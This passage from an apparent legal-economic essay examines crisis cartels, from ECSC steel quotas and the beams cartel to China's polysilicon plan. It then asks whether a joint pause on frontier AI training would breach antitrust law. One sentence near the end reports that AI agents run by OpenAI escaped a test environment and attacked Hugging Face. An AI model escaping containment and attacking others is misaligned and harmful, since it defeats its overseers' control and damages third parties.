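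*North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) applied the supervision requirement to a state agency. Practising dentists held most of the seats on the board that regulated dentistry in North Carolina. The board told non-dentists, who often charged less than dentists, to stop offering teeth whitening. The Court held that a board controlled by active members of the trade it regulates needs supervision just as a private group does. The supervisor can't compete in that market. It must have the power to veto or change decisions, and it must actually review their substance, not just the procedure.

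The raisin programme would have a reasonable chance of passing this test, because state officials held hearings on the growers' plan and could rewrite it. Oklahoma's oil quotas might pass too, despite the umpires' salaries, because the state commission made the decisions. Competitors, including AI developers, would get no immunity if a governor merely encouraged them to hold back production.

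## Steel quotas under the European Coal and Steel Community

In October 1980 the European Commission ordered steelmakers across Western Europe to limit their production, and kept some of the limits in place until 1988. Steel came under a separate treaty, signed in 1951, which created the European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC) and let the Commission set quotas itself, as Oklahoma had done for oil. When synthetic fibre producers wanted to cut capacity in the same years, the Commission could only approve or reject what they had agreed among themselves.

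### Public quotas and private cartels in one treaty

The power came from Article 58. Under the text in EUR-Lex's *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community*, the Commission could impose production quotas on three conditions:

1. Demand had fallen, and the Commission considered that the Community faced a "manifest crisis".
2. The milder measures in Article 57 weren't enough to deal with it.
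3. The Commission had consulted an advisory committee, and the Council, where the member governments vote, had agreed.

The treaty made quotas easier to end than to continue. If the Commission proposed ending them, they ended unless the governments voted unanimously to keep them. If a government made the proposal, a simple majority was enough to keep them.

The Commission could also charge a levy on each tonne a company produced above a reference level, and give the money to companies whose production had fallen too far. The Irish beef processors later designed a levy with a similar threshold, which the European Court of Justice condemned. The two levies differed legally because competitors had set the beef levy themselves.

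Article 65 of the same treaty banned agreements among companies to fix prices, restrict production or share markets. The Commission could authorise some specialisation, joint-buying and joint-selling agreements. It could also impose quotas itself, but it could not authorise a quota scheme agreed among steelmakers, even in a crisis. The treaty allowed a higher maximum fine if the purpose of an agreement was to restrict production, technical development or investment.

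### From voluntary targets to compulsory quotas

European steelmakers had too much capacity from the mid-1970s. In a parliamentary debate (Hansard, *HC Deb 28 July 1981 vol 9 cc1097-135*), a British minister blamed heavy investment, much of it funded by governments, and much lower demand than expected.

The Commission tried milder measures before imposing quotas. According to an editorial note to the *EEC Commission Decision no. 962/77/ECSC of 4 May 1977*, the Commission announced a common steel policy in December 1976. Under this policy, it would oppose investment projects where it foresaw a surplus and hold talks with producers to coordinate their investment plans.

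From January 1977, under the Simonet Plan, the Commission suggested delivery levels each quarter, and each company separately promised the Commission that it would adjust to them. On paper, the plan therefore contained no agreement among competitors. It didn't stabilise the market, and in 1978 the Commission added guide prices and minimum prices under the first Davignon Plan, named after the industry commissioner who also encouraged the fibre producers. The producers' association, Eurofer, helped run these arrangements.

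Like any cartel, these voluntary arrangements gave each company a reason to cheat. In the summer of 1980 demand suddenly dropped, and prices fell while costs rose. The British minister told Parliament that "mutual confidence between producers" had broken down. On 31 October the Commission declared a manifest crisis, with the Council's unanimous assent, and made quotas compulsory for most steel products.

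### How the quotas worked

Each quarter the Commission set a production target for each category of steel. It then set each company's production quota by cutting the company's reference production, a figure based on its past output, by a percentage. Each company also got a smaller quota for deliveries within the Community.

Suppose two mills can each make 100,000 tonnes a quarter. One has a reference production of 90,000 tonnes. The other opened recently and has a reference production of only 50,000. If the Commission cuts both by 20%, their quotas are:

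90,000 × 0.80 = 72,000 tonnes

50,000 × 0.80 = 40,000 tonnes

The newer mill has to run at 40% of capacity, even if it makes steel more cheaply than the older one. If each mill may deliver three-quarters of its quota within the Community, the older mill can sell 54,000 tonnes there. It has to export the other 18,000 tonnes or not make them.

Companies therefore had good reason to dispute their reference figures. The British company Alpha Steel, for example, went to court over its quota for the second quarter of 1981, which the Commission had based on a reference production of 80,803 tonnes (Reischl, 1981, *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Reischl*).

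**Fines.** The Commission could fine a company up to the full value of the steel it produced in breach of its quota. If the older mill made 80,000 tonnes instead of 72,000, and steel sold for 300 ecus a tonne, the maximum fine would be:

8,000 × 300 = 2.4 million ecus

A mill that sold 8,000 tonnes above its quota and earned 80 ecus on each would gain only 640,000 ecus, so a fine well below the maximum could deter it. The 1980 rules set a standard fine and left the Commission little discretion to waive it. The Commission fined two companies for the last quarter of 1980, then four, seven, nine and one for the next four quarters, a minister reported in Hansard's *HC Deb 18 February 1983 vol 37 cc293-4W* (1983). American companies under the NIRA codes had faced much less risk of punishment.

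Under rules adopted in 1983, companies could transfer or sell quotas to one another after notifying the Commission, as the Court of Justice's *Cockerill-Sambre v Commission* (1987) explains. Trading could correct some of the unfairness in the example. If the newer mill earned 80 ecus on an extra tonne and the older one earned 30, both would gain if the older mill sold the newer one a tonne of quota for 50 ecus. Mills with lower costs would then make more of the steel, but the total supply to buyers would not increase.

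### Who bore the cuts

In *Klöckner-Werke v Commission* (1982), the German steelmaker Klöckner challenged the quotas before the Court of Justice, claiming that the Council hadn't properly assented to them, that the Commission had ignored a duty to guarantee a minimum level of employment, and that the quotas shouldn't restrict exports. The Court held that production quotas inevitably affect what a company can sell abroad, and that Article 58 didn't oblige the Commission to exempt steel made for export.

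Klöckner also asked for larger quotas because of exceptional difficulties. The Commission refused on 19 October 1981 and fined the company nine days later for exceeding its limits.

Later disputes concerned the split between production and delivery quotas. A company with an unusually small delivery quota had to export more of its steel, often at lower prices. As the Court of Justice recalled in *Società Finanziaria Siderurgica Finsider SpA (in liquidation) v Commission* (1994), it had annulled Article 5, which governed these allocations in the last quota decision. The Commission had by then spent almost eight years dividing the market, with company data and legal powers that no private cartel has, and still hadn't found a lawful formula.

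### Did the quotas shrink the industry?

Between the mid-1970s and the late 1980s, employment in the Community's steel industry roughly halved. Producers closed tens of millions of tonnes of capacity, and governments paid tens of billions of ecus in aid. It is hard to say how much the quotas contributed to the closures. Like Japan's output cartels, the quotas limited production without requiring producers to close plants.

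State aid probably did more than the quotas to close plants, because from 1981 the Commission generally allowed it only in return for capacity cuts. But aid had helped create the surplus, and companies that managed without it had to compete with subsidized rivals.

A second attempt, in the 1990s, went worse. The Commission offered help with restructuring and more lenient treatment of state aid in return for closures. The Independent reported that in many cases the aid went ahead, but the industry didn't make the 19 million tonnes of cuts that the plan required. Unlike the 1980s scheme, this plan had no compulsory quotas, but it may instead have fallen short because governments paid the aid before they could be sure of the closures.

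### The steel beams cartel

The quotas on steel beams, which builders use in the frames of large structures, ended on 30 June 1988, but the producers' committees continued. Eurofer had set up a committee for each main product during the crisis, and these had helped the Commission manage the slump. The beams committee met at least 25 times between April 1987 and December 1990, and the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 16 February 1994* (1994) describes what its members did at those meetings.

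They agreed on prices and exchanged figures for each company's orders, country by country. From early 1989 at the latest, the French group Usinor Sacilor collected and distributed these figures every week. Companies whose orders went above their "normal" level had to explain why. For the last quarter of 1989, the French producer Unimétal told the committee how much steel the French market should receive and how much of it Unimétal would supply. That left about 33,000 tonnes a month for the other members to share. Most of them delivered what they had planned or less, but Thyssen, Ferdofin and British Steel delivered substantially more.

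The idea of a normal level came partly from the quota system. In 1984 the Commission considered it essential to preserve traditional patterns of trade between countries while the industry restructured. By 1987 it had decided that preserving them was inconsistent with a common market, but the producers continued to protect them.

Producers could no longer blame a slump, because beam production in the Community rose by more than 14% in 1988 and market conditions stayed very good until the end of 1990. The European Commission estimated that price increases in the first half of 1989 brought in at least 20 million ecus, though it couldn't say how much of this was due to the cartel rather than strong demand.

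Inspectors searched the companies' offices in January 1991. In February 1994 the Commission found that 17 steelmakers and Eurofer had broken Article 65, and fined 14 of the companies more than 104 million ecus in total.

### How far official encouragement helped

Some companies argued that Article 65 hadn't fully applied while the Commission was imposing quotas. The Commission replied that a public limit on competition doesn't entitle companies to add private ones. But it accepted that the companies might have misunderstood this, so it imposed no fines for anything they had done before July 1988.

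Most of the companies also claimed that the Commission had known about their agreements. This was plausible, because after the quotas ended the Commission collected statistics on production and deliveries until 1990, and its industry department met regularly with producers to discuss the market. According to The Independent, the companies said they had asked the department's officials for guidance and received conflicting advice or none. The newspaper also quoted an analyst who said that Brussels still faxed production guidelines to steelmakers every month.

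The Court of First Instance, as the EU's General Court was then called, found that the companies had hidden their agreements from the Commission, and that nobody had shown that the industry officials knew about the price fixing. Usinor Sacilor had prepared a memo on ways to evade the competition rules. In November 1988, Eurofer held a meeting where the committees' secretaries were due to discuss how to draft minutes, and the final minutes of beams meetings were usually worded more cautiously than the drafts.

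The agreements would have been unlawful even if officials had been proved to know about them. The Court of First Instance held that the ban bound the Commission as well as the companies, so the Commission couldn't exempt the companies. British Steel, by then called Corus, failed to overturn this reasoning in the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (2003). The American oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum* had lost on much the same point.

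Official encouragement did affect the size of the fines. The industry department had expected producers to meet and discuss likely prices, so the Court of First Instance compared the cartel's effect with that of the general discussions officials had accepted, rather than with a market in which producers never spoke. It concluded that the Commission had somewhat exaggerated the harm. In *Preussag Stahl AG v Commission of the European Communities* (1999), the court therefore cut the price-fixing part of the fine by 15%, or 811,410 ecus, out of a total fine of 9.5 million. British Steel's fine fell much further, from 32 million ecus to €20 million, but mainly because the court removed an increase for repeat offending, as a table in its *Fines upheld in the "Steel Beams" cases* (1999) shows.

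The Luxembourg producer ARBED escaped its €10 million fine in 2003, but the Commission adopted a new decision against its successors in 2006. In March 2011, more than 20 years after the conduct, the Court of Justice upheld a €10 million fine, according to SteelOrbis' *EU's highest court upholds fines against ArcelorMittal and ThyssenKrupp* (2011).

### Ending an authorised restraint

The producers had plenty of notice that the quotas would end. The Court of First Instance found that they knew by September 1985 that they were in a transitional period, and that their agreements were meant to prevent or distort the return to normal competition. In May 1988, during an investigation of stainless steel producers, the Commission also warned publicly that it wouldn't tolerate private arrangements.

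When the Commission ended the steel quotas, it left in place the contacts that had grown up around them. The same people kept meeting, with a legitimate reason to discuss the market and years of practice at comparing deliveries. The companies were still responsible for what they agreed, but these meetings made it unusually easy for them to agree.

In July 1990, after the Commission fined the stainless steel producers, Eurofer told its committees to stop circulating individual companies' figures. Its own office would instead collect the figures and publish only totals, a safer practice that the Commission accepted. By October, several beam producers were again exchanging individual order figures.

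## How enforcers answered requests for crisis cartels from 2008 onward

Twenty years after the European steel quotas ended, the financial crisis left companies in many industries short of customers, and some asked for relief from competition law. European governments were already rescuing banks on a huge scale. Smits, the chief legal counsel of the Dutch competition authority, later recalled that by the end of 2008 there were rumours of "the end of competition law". Enforcers in Washington, Brussels and London replied that they would keep prosecuting cartels.

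### The first replies

In a speech on 11 May 2009, Christine Varney, the new head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that the NIRA codes had restricted output and raised prices. She concluded that nothing adequately replaces a competitive market, particularly in hard times, and that antitrust enforcement has to be part of a government's response to a crisis. "Passive monitoring of market participants is not an option," she said. Two days later her deputy for economics, Carl Shapiro, described in more detail the damage that lax enforcement did in the 1930s.

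Philip Lowe, then the European Commission's most senior competition official, wrote in *Competition Policy and the Global Economic Crisis* (2009) that the Commission "stands firm" on the competition rules. In January 2009 John Fingleton, who ran Britain's Office of Fair Trading (OFT), gave a speech called "Competition Policy in Troubled Times". Smits cites it as a notable example of enforcers refusing to relax the rules.

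The OECD held its forum on crisis cartels in February 2011 and received 22 written submissions. In its submission, which quotes Varney at length, the United States said its law offered no exemption, defence or special treatment for any industry because of a downturn. The Antitrust Division had filed 72 criminal cases in the year to September 2009 and said it hadn't noticed any change in the types of cartels being formed. The lack of a noticeable change is weak evidence about the recession's effect on cartels, because prosecutors often take years to uncover one.

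The Division also checked claims of hardship against the facts. Signature Flight Support had agreed in 2008 to sell some of its business at Indianapolis airport so that a merger could go ahead. In 2009 it asked for more time, saying the market for such businesses had collapsed because of the financial crisis. According to the American submission to the OECD, the Division opposed the request and the court refused it, noting that at least two bidders had made offers.

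Enforcement became stricter in the European countries with the deepest slumps. Greece, Ireland and Portugal had to strengthen their competition authorities or laws in return for emergency loans from the EU and the International Monetary Fund. Ireland, for example, had to reform its law to allow more credible penalties, including possible fines.

### The lesson of earlier slumps

Enforcers relied heavily on the claim that cartels make slumps last longer. The OECD repeated it in December 2020, when its competition committee discussed recovery from the pandemic. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the roundtable on the Role of Competition Policy* (2023) concludes that weakening or suspending competition law "slows and delays economic recovery", and calls the evidence for this ample.

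Most of that evidence comes from the NIRA. OECD's *The Role of Competition Policy in Promoting Economic Recovery* (2020), the background paper for the meeting, reports claims that the policy may have prolonged the Depression by seven years. It also gives an estimate that wholesale prices were 24% higher in 1935 and 14% higher in 1939 than they would otherwise have been.

"Ample" overstates what economists agree on. The paper relies on Cole and Ohanian, whose estimates include the effects of the New Deal's labour policies, and it doesn't mention the economists who found that the codes had little effect on margins or output. The NIRA is good evidence against suspending competition law across an economy, but it is a poor guide to a narrow agreement on surplus plant, such as ten brick makers closing three kilns, because its codes covered most industries and also raised wages.

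The other main example is Japan in the 1990s, where the government restricted competition in some industries with price controls, import barriers and cartels. The OECD paper lists these policies among the main causes of the long recession, and reports that Fingleton used the example in evidence to the House of Commons in 2009. Japanese industries with strong competition at home did better abroad. But the government had mostly protected industries that were already doing badly abroad, so their weakness may have been a cause of the cartels as well as a result of them.

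### Mergers and state aid

Enforcers could also say that troubled companies had better options. In 2009, some representatives of American newspapers asked Congress for antitrust immunity for all newspaper mergers and joint ventures. Shapiro told Congress that newspapers didn't need it. Existing law already left them room to share costs or try new business models, and a paper about to close might be able to merge with a rival under the failing-firm defence.

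Mergers can go wrong too, especially if a government rushes them. In 2008 Lloyds, a British bank, wanted to buy its struggling rival HBOS, the country's largest mortgage lender. The OFT found competition problems, but the government created a new public-interest test, the stability of the financial system, and used it to allow the deal. Lloyds then needed a bailout, and Britain permanently lost a competitor. The OECD paper reasonably uses the case to argue against relaxing merger control in a crisis. But the case also weakens the argument that a merger is safer than a closure agreement, which can at least have an end date.

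State aid was the other alternative. From October 2008 the Commission published rules for rescuing banks, and later for helping other companies. One of its officials compared the process to a car wash. Governments submitted rescue schemes on Friday afternoon, the Commission removed the parts that harmed competition over the weekend, and the schemes began on Monday morning.

Aid may save a sound company that has temporarily run out of cash, but it doesn't remove surplus capacity and may even preserve it, as it did in the steel industry before the Commission made aid conditional on closures. The OECD summary therefore advises governments to set an end date for aid and to withhold it from "zombie" firms, which can pay the interest on their debts but never repay them.

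### Barges and empty offices

Dutch companies proposed two capacity schemes during the slump, and Smits describes how his authority responded.

In 2010 barge operators wanted to lay up some of their vessels until business improved, so that prices would stay high enough for the rest to keep operating. Their crisis committee said openly that it didn't want to remove capacity for good, and submitted an economic analysis suggesting that prices would fall. The authority's economists disagreed, and the authority told the operators informally that the plan was deliberately anticompetitive. The case was easy because the plan would have raised prices in a temporary slump without making the fleet more efficient.

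The second scheme, in 2012, was for office buildings. Owners, banks and public authorities agreed to set up regional funds that would use a levy on office space to pay for demolishing surplus offices. The aims included higher rents and room for new offices. Banks agreed to avoid financing projects that would add to total office space. One minister had approved the plan and another signed it. By then journalists had asked the competition authority about it, and the parties added a promise that the funds would obey competition law. Several towns later backed out. The authority never ruled on the plan and said only that it would examine any fund in the context of that fund's regional market.

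The office plan was more plausibly a response to structural overcapacity than the barge plan was. But the banks' promise would have made it harder for anyone outside the scheme to build, much as the Irish beef processors' limits on land use would have kept out new slaughterhouses.

### Who should choose the plants?

Enforcers also doubted that companies would agree to close the least efficient plants. The Commission's rule is that market forces should remove surplus capacity, because the Commission assumes that they will usually remove those plants. Owners who negotiate the cuts may instead settle on any division they can all accept.

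Kokkoris questions the first half of that comparison, arguing that companies shrinking on their own may not close their least efficient capacity, so agreements to cut capacity are likely to be better for the economy in the long run. The economic models support his premise in some cases, since a large, low-cost firm may leave before a small, higher-cost one. But his conclusion also requires companies to choose what to close better together than they would separately. The evidence from Japanese cement is discouraging, because inefficient firms there were no more likely to cut capacity than efficient ones.

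### The case for narrow exceptions

Some of the countries that made submissions in 2011 have more permissive laws on such agreements. South Africa's competition authority can exempt an agreement that changes an industry's productive capacity, if the change is needed to stop the industry's decline. Colombia's government can authorise agreements that protect the stability of a basic sector of the economy.

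The case for such exceptions is stronger in poorer countries. The alternatives that European and American enforcers recommend require courts that can handle large bankruptcies, buyers with money, and a government that can afford aid. Where these are missing, a factory that fails in a slump may close for good even if it would have been profitable later, and its workers may have no unemployment benefits. However, a country with weak courts is also likely to have a weak competition authority, which would have to check the companies' forecasts and ensure the agreement ended on time.

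Enforcers in richer countries were more flexible about fines. Kokkoris notes that both EU and American authorities reduced them for companies in financial difficulty. This is easier to justify than permitting the cartel, because a fine that bankrupts a company leaves its customers with one fewer supplier.

French courts disagreed about whether a crisis across an industry should reduce cartel fines. In January 2010 the Paris appeal court held that the competition authority hadn't taken enough account of the crisis when it fined a steel cartel. In March 2011 France's highest civil court held, in a case about temporary staff agencies, that a court could consider a particular company's ability to pay, but not a crisis in its whole industry. American sentencing rules make the same distinction. If a slump by itself reduced fines, they would deter cartels less during slumps, when companies most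 want to form them.

### Cooperation in the pandemic

In 2020 many companies faced a different problem, because hospitals needed more masks, gowns and medicines than anyone could supply. The International Competition Network (ICN), an association of competition authorities, said that April that competitors might need to cooperate temporarily to supply scarce products. The ICN's *Horizontal Cooperation and Crisis Cartels at times of COVID-19* (2022) lists 33 jurisdictions whose authorities issued statements or guidelines.

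Companies could, for example, coordinate the transport of raw materials, work out which medicines might run short, and share total figures for production and capacity through an independent third party. They generally couldn't fix prices or reduce output. The European Commission also required cooperation to be designed to increase output.

The authorities also required that cooperation respond to the pandemic, last no longer than necessary, and involve no more contact than the task required. New Zealand's authority wanted companies to review regularly whether they still needed to cooperate, and to have a procedure for stopping. Encouragement from a public body could count in the companies' favour in Europe and New Zealand, but only as one factor.

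The United States had a small precedent in a 2006 law that gave companies limited antitrust immunity for meetings about developing products against pandemics. The health department had to chair the meetings, and the antitrust agencies could attend. By early 2011, only one study group had potentially qualified.

Demand had also collapsed in industries such as air travel, but the guidelines didn't let competitors cut capacity together to match. Authorities had reason to treat falling demand differently from shortages. If rivals cooperate to make more masks and their help proves unnecessary, buyers have some extra masks, but if rivals agree to cut output and the slump soon ends, buyers pay too much.

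**Cars.** The German cartel office came closer to approving a restructuring agreement. In June 2020 it accepted a plan from the car industry's trade association for restarting production and restructuring struggling suppliers. Companies could exchange information, mostly in aggregate form, through a few employees who took no part in negotiations with suppliers. Companies did not have to join, suppliers could restart when they liked, and the restructuring process had to finish by the end of 2021.

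In the OECD's *Summary of Discussion of the Roundtable on the Role of Competition Policy* (2023), German officials say they probably wouldn't have reacted the same way without the crisis, but they deny that they applied the law leniently. Both can be true if they applied the same legal test to facts that the crisis had changed. A car factory needs every part to run, so one supplier that restarted late could have stopped many others. The plan was also meant to restart production, which fits the general pattern.

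**Farm products.** Farmers were the main exception. In spring 2020 the European Commission let producers of milk, potatoes and live plants, including flowers, agree on measures to stabilise their markets for up to six months. Dairy farmers could plan how much milk to produce, and potato growers could keep potatoes off the market. The EU's farm rules allow such agreements when a market is severely out of balance. Legislators had created this exception long before the pandemic, as the US Congress had done for farm cooperatives.

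### When the OECD would allow a crisis cartel

OECD officials expected more requests for crisis cartels after the pandemic and wanted authorities to treat them with "extreme caution". The conditions that the OECD summary and the background paper give for accepting a crisis cartel are close to those for a European exemption.

At the meeting, the officials suggested a stricter test, under which authorities should consider a crisis cartel only if the market's competitive structure would deteriorate more without the agreement than with it. The owners of the two identical plants in the earlier example would fail it, because their market ends up with one plant either way and the agreement only brings that forward. Yet such a war of attrition is the main reason the European Commission accepts for why companies might need an agreement. An industry might pass the test if several weak firms were about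 to fail together and leave buyers with a single supplier.

### China's polysilicon producers

The largest recent proposal for a crisis cartel came from China's producers of polysilicon, the purified silicon in most solar panels. They had built far more capacity than panel makers needed and were losing money. In 2025 the Chinese government was campaigning against "involution", meaning ruinous price competition. The producers had some reason to think the government wanted them to cut capacity together.

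Nine Chinese polysilicon producers formed a joint venture in December, according to Lu (2025), in *China’s Top Polysilicon Producers Band Together to Tackle Overcapacity, Steady Prices*. pv magazine's *China’s first polysilicon consolidation steps unlikely to move prices in Q1* (2025) put the venture's size at 3 billion yuan (about $426 million) and quoted an analyst who said that the funding, the cuts and the governance were all unresolved.

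The full plan was much bigger. The six largest producers would raise about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) to buy and idle roughly a third of the country's production, as reported in pv magazine's *China’s competition regulator halts $7 billion plan to consolidate polysilicon industry* (2026). The six had nearly 2.5 million tonnes of yearly capacity and everyone else had 700,000. If "a third" refers to capacity, the plan needed to remove:

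3.2 million ÷ 3 = about 1.07 million tonnes

If the fund had closed every plant outside the group, the six producers would have owned the whole Chinese industry and still had to idle about 370,000 tonnes of their own capacity. Trivium China's *Regulators strike down solar industry consolidation efforts* (2026) describes the venture as a way to retire excess capacity from smaller producers, so this wasn't a remote possibility. The producers had also stepped up coordinated production cuts in the preceding months.

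On 6 January 2026 the competition regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation, called the six producers and their trade association to a closed meeting in Beijing. It warned them not to coordinate capacity, sales volumes or prices, according to PV Tech's *Chinese polysilicon leaders warned off coordination over monopoly concerns* (2026). They had until 20 January to submit plans to correct their conduct, an industry consultant said in TaiyangNews' *China Warns Polysilicon Firms Over Monopoly Risks*. Polysilicon futures fell sharply.

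Accounts of the meeting come from unnamed sources and a leaked memo, so the regulator's legal reasoning is uncertain. It could have considered an exemption, because China's Anti-Monopoly Law allows agreements that relieve serious overproduction during a downturn if the companies show that the agreement won't severely restrict competition and that consumers will share the benefits. Producers with 78% of the country's capacity would have found the first point hard to prove.

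The intervention may have shown that officials wanted less capacity but didn't want the largest producers to arrange it, although an industry source quoted in OPIS's *China Solar Faces Regulatory Reset With Halt to Coordinated Controls* called it a "policy reversal". The Chinese companies had relied on a general campaign, much as the American oil companies had relied on encouragement from officials in the 1930s. South Korea's petrochemical companies were safer, because parliament had passed a law allowing joint action a week before the Chinese producers set up their venture.

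pv magazine later reported that the Chinese authorities had given no sign that the plan would resume. Karen Tang, an editor at Dow Jones, told the magazine that without new measures polysilicon prices would probably lose the momentum they had gained since July 2025.

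## Is a joint halt on frontier training an agreed output restriction?

China's polysilicon producers wanted to hold back production because they had built too many plants. In 2026 several frontier AI developers also discussed holding back, but their industry was growing. They worried that their models were improving faster than anyone could make them safe.

An American court would start with the same issues as in a dairy buyout case, and would consider the developers' reasons later, if at all.

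### The proposals

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all developers to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that none of them could be confident the others would follow. A developer that stopped alone would lose customers to its rivals, as would an owner who closed a surplus plant alone.

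Other proposals try to solve this by making developers stop together. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett suggested one in 2023, which Felstead considers the most developed. It works like this:

1. Frontier models go through tests for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops working on it.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop developing similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the capability and look for ways to reduce the danger.
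5. Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

In the loosest version of the scheme, each developer decides for itself, under public pressure, whether to pause. In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. In a stricter version, developers sign an agreement to pause.

In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The statement appeared in an essay on recursive self-improvement, the prospect of AI systems that can design and build their own successors. In Anthropic's view, a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. They would also have to settle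 what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called on developers to improve their models more slowly, though he expected progress would "still seem fast". The law firm Holland & Knight describes his plan in three steps. Developers would first give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do without waiting for others. Developers in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits. Finally, governments would seek a wider agreement including non-democratic countries.

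The second step raises most of the antitrust problems. It could include checkpoints, so that a model able to break into software at a certain success rate would have to pass specified safety checks before its developer took it further. Amodei also suggested possible limits on three things:

- the amount of computing power used for training
- the form that training runs take
- the use of AI systems to improve AI systems

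Holland & Knight stresses that Amodei wants to pace development, not stop it. But an agreement to postpone or cap training runs raises the same legal issue as an agreement to stop them.

### The case for condemning a halt without weighing it

The argument that a joint halt is illegal per se has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The developers are competitors, and they have agreed with one another.
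2. Their agreement limits output.
3. The limit is naked, because it serves no wider joint activity.
4. A court therefore condemns the agreement without weighing its harm against its benefits.

The first premise is true of any joint halt by definition, and an effective halt would be hard to disguise. Felstead points out that developers need firm commitments, notice of failed tests, verification, and consequences for anyone who defects. Each of these would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

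Using an auditor helps only a little. The developers wouldn't sign anything with one another, but each would sign knowing that a rival's failed test could stop its own work, and that its rivals had accepted the same condition. Felstead thinks this arrangement is easier to defend than a formal agreement but still works much like one.

A developer that really acts alone avoids the problem. In November 2026, Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposed principles for legislation. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Nobody else had to agree to either measure. The legal waiting period Amodei proposed was much longer, at 60 to 90 days, perhaps because a company that waits alone can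 lose customers to rivals that don't.

### Does stopping research limit output?

The developers' best reply to the second premise is that a training run is research. They sell access to finished models, all of which would stay on sale during a halt.

A halt might even let developers sell more. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and uses 60,000 for training and 40,000 to answer customers' requests. If it stops training and can use every chip for customers, its output, measured in requests answered, can rise to two and a half times its previous level. It may cut its price to attract the extra requests.

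But its customers don't get the better model that the training run would have produced. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement to limit the "quantity, quality or pace" of production as an output restriction. That makes economic sense when companies compete largely by releasing better models. If a new model usually forces rivals to cut the price of older ones, a halt would also protect current prices.

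The comparison with factories also favours the plaintiffs. A training run is more like building a plant than running one, because it produces the model that customers later use. When owners agree not to build new plants, they limit future supply, even if every existing plant is running at full capacity.

American enforcers have objected to an agreed slowdown in research before. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired to hold back the development of pollution controls. The companies settled that year without admitting anything, so no court decided whether the per se rule applied. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.

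Those carmakers were accused of delaying equipment that would have protected the public, whereas AI developers would be delaying models that they think could harm it. That difference matters to whether the developers would have a good reason for a halt, but it doesn't help them argue that research falls outside competition.

The reply about research is stronger for some of the proposed limits than for others. Much depends on whether a company can work around a given limit, as with limits on farmland or cage space.

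| Agreed limit | What a developer could still do | Closest earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| No frontier training runs | Sell and adjust existing models | Dairy farmers who sold their whole herds |
| Cap on computing power per run | Find methods that need less computing | Potato growers who planted fewer acres |
| Restrictions on the form of training | Reach the same capability another way | Egg producers who gave hens more room |
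| Less use of AI to improve AI | Have people do more of the work | Cotton mills that limited machine hours |

A cap on computing would slow progress without ending it. Suppose developers would otherwise use four times as much computing in next year's training runs, and better methods will double what they get from each unit. Without a cap, next year's runs would be equivalent to using eight times as much computing with today's methods. If the developers agree to stay at today's level of computing, the runs will still be equivalent to using twice as much.

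Customers would therefore see better models every year under the cap. Slower growth can still be an output restriction, as in the shale-oil claims, but a plaintiff would have to show how much further the developers would have advanced without the cap. The developers could also argue that courts know too little about such limits to condemn them automatically.

The Third Circuit gave that kind of argument more weight in the egg case than the Supreme Court had in the NCAA case. A complete stop to frontier training would probably count as an output limit under either approach, but a restriction on one training method might not.

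Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, thought research itself was unlikely to slow but suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Developers who agreed to do this couldn't say they were limiting only research, since the product would already exist.

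An agreement not to release models would also do less for safety than a halt to training. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Holland & Knight reports that about 95% of the agents were running an internal research model. Keeping that model unreleased wouldn't have prevented the attack.

### Bare halts and halts tied to testing

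The third premise depends most on how the developers design the halt. Suppose they all agree to stop training for six months but otherwise act independently. A court would probably call the limit a naked restraint, whatever their motives, because it serves no joint project.

Developers would have a better argument under the scheme Alaga and Schuett propose, because the pause leads to an investigation and ends when the problem is under control. To avoid the per se rule this way, they would have to show that the testing and repair were a real joint activity and that the pause was reasonably necessary for it.

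They could probably show the first. Felstead's earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), lists several ways for developers to cooperate on safety, including joint tests, incident reports and shared computing for safety work. These can produce benefits that one developer might not achieve alone. But most don't require anyone to stop training, so a court would want to know why this agreement does.

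If developer A's model fails a test, A has an obvious reason to stop training while it investigates. It is less clear why its rival B must stop too, since researchers can examine A's model whether or not B keeps training.

B's model might have the same dangerous capability. That would justify pausing similar models until someone has tested them, but not pausing everything at the frontier. A might also want B to stop so that A doesn't fall behind, but if that is the only reason, B's agreement to stop is just a promise not to compete.

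A could better argue that if it loses its lead each time it reports a failure, it has a reason to test less carefully or keep quiet. If its rivals pause, A loses less by reporting honestly, and the joint investigation depends on honest reporting. Courts accept a similar argument when someone sells a business and promises not to open a competing one nearby. The buyer might not pay for the business without that promise, but the promise can't be broader than the sale requires.

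A plaintiff could answer that a milder restriction would be enough. For example, A could report its failure to an auditor who kept A's identity secret, so that rivals had less chance to exploit it. The developers would then need evidence that this wouldn't work, perhaps because rivals would soon notice that A had stopped. Their case would be strongest if the pause covered only models with the same capability and ended as soon as the tests allowed.

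Amodei's checkpoints resemble the egg producers' certification programme, which set a standard without limiting how many eggs anyone could produce. A developer could train as many models as it liked if they passed the safety checks. But if nobody yet knows how to pass one of the checks, it stops every developer that reaches it. A court would then want to know who chose the standard and whether they expected any model to meet it.

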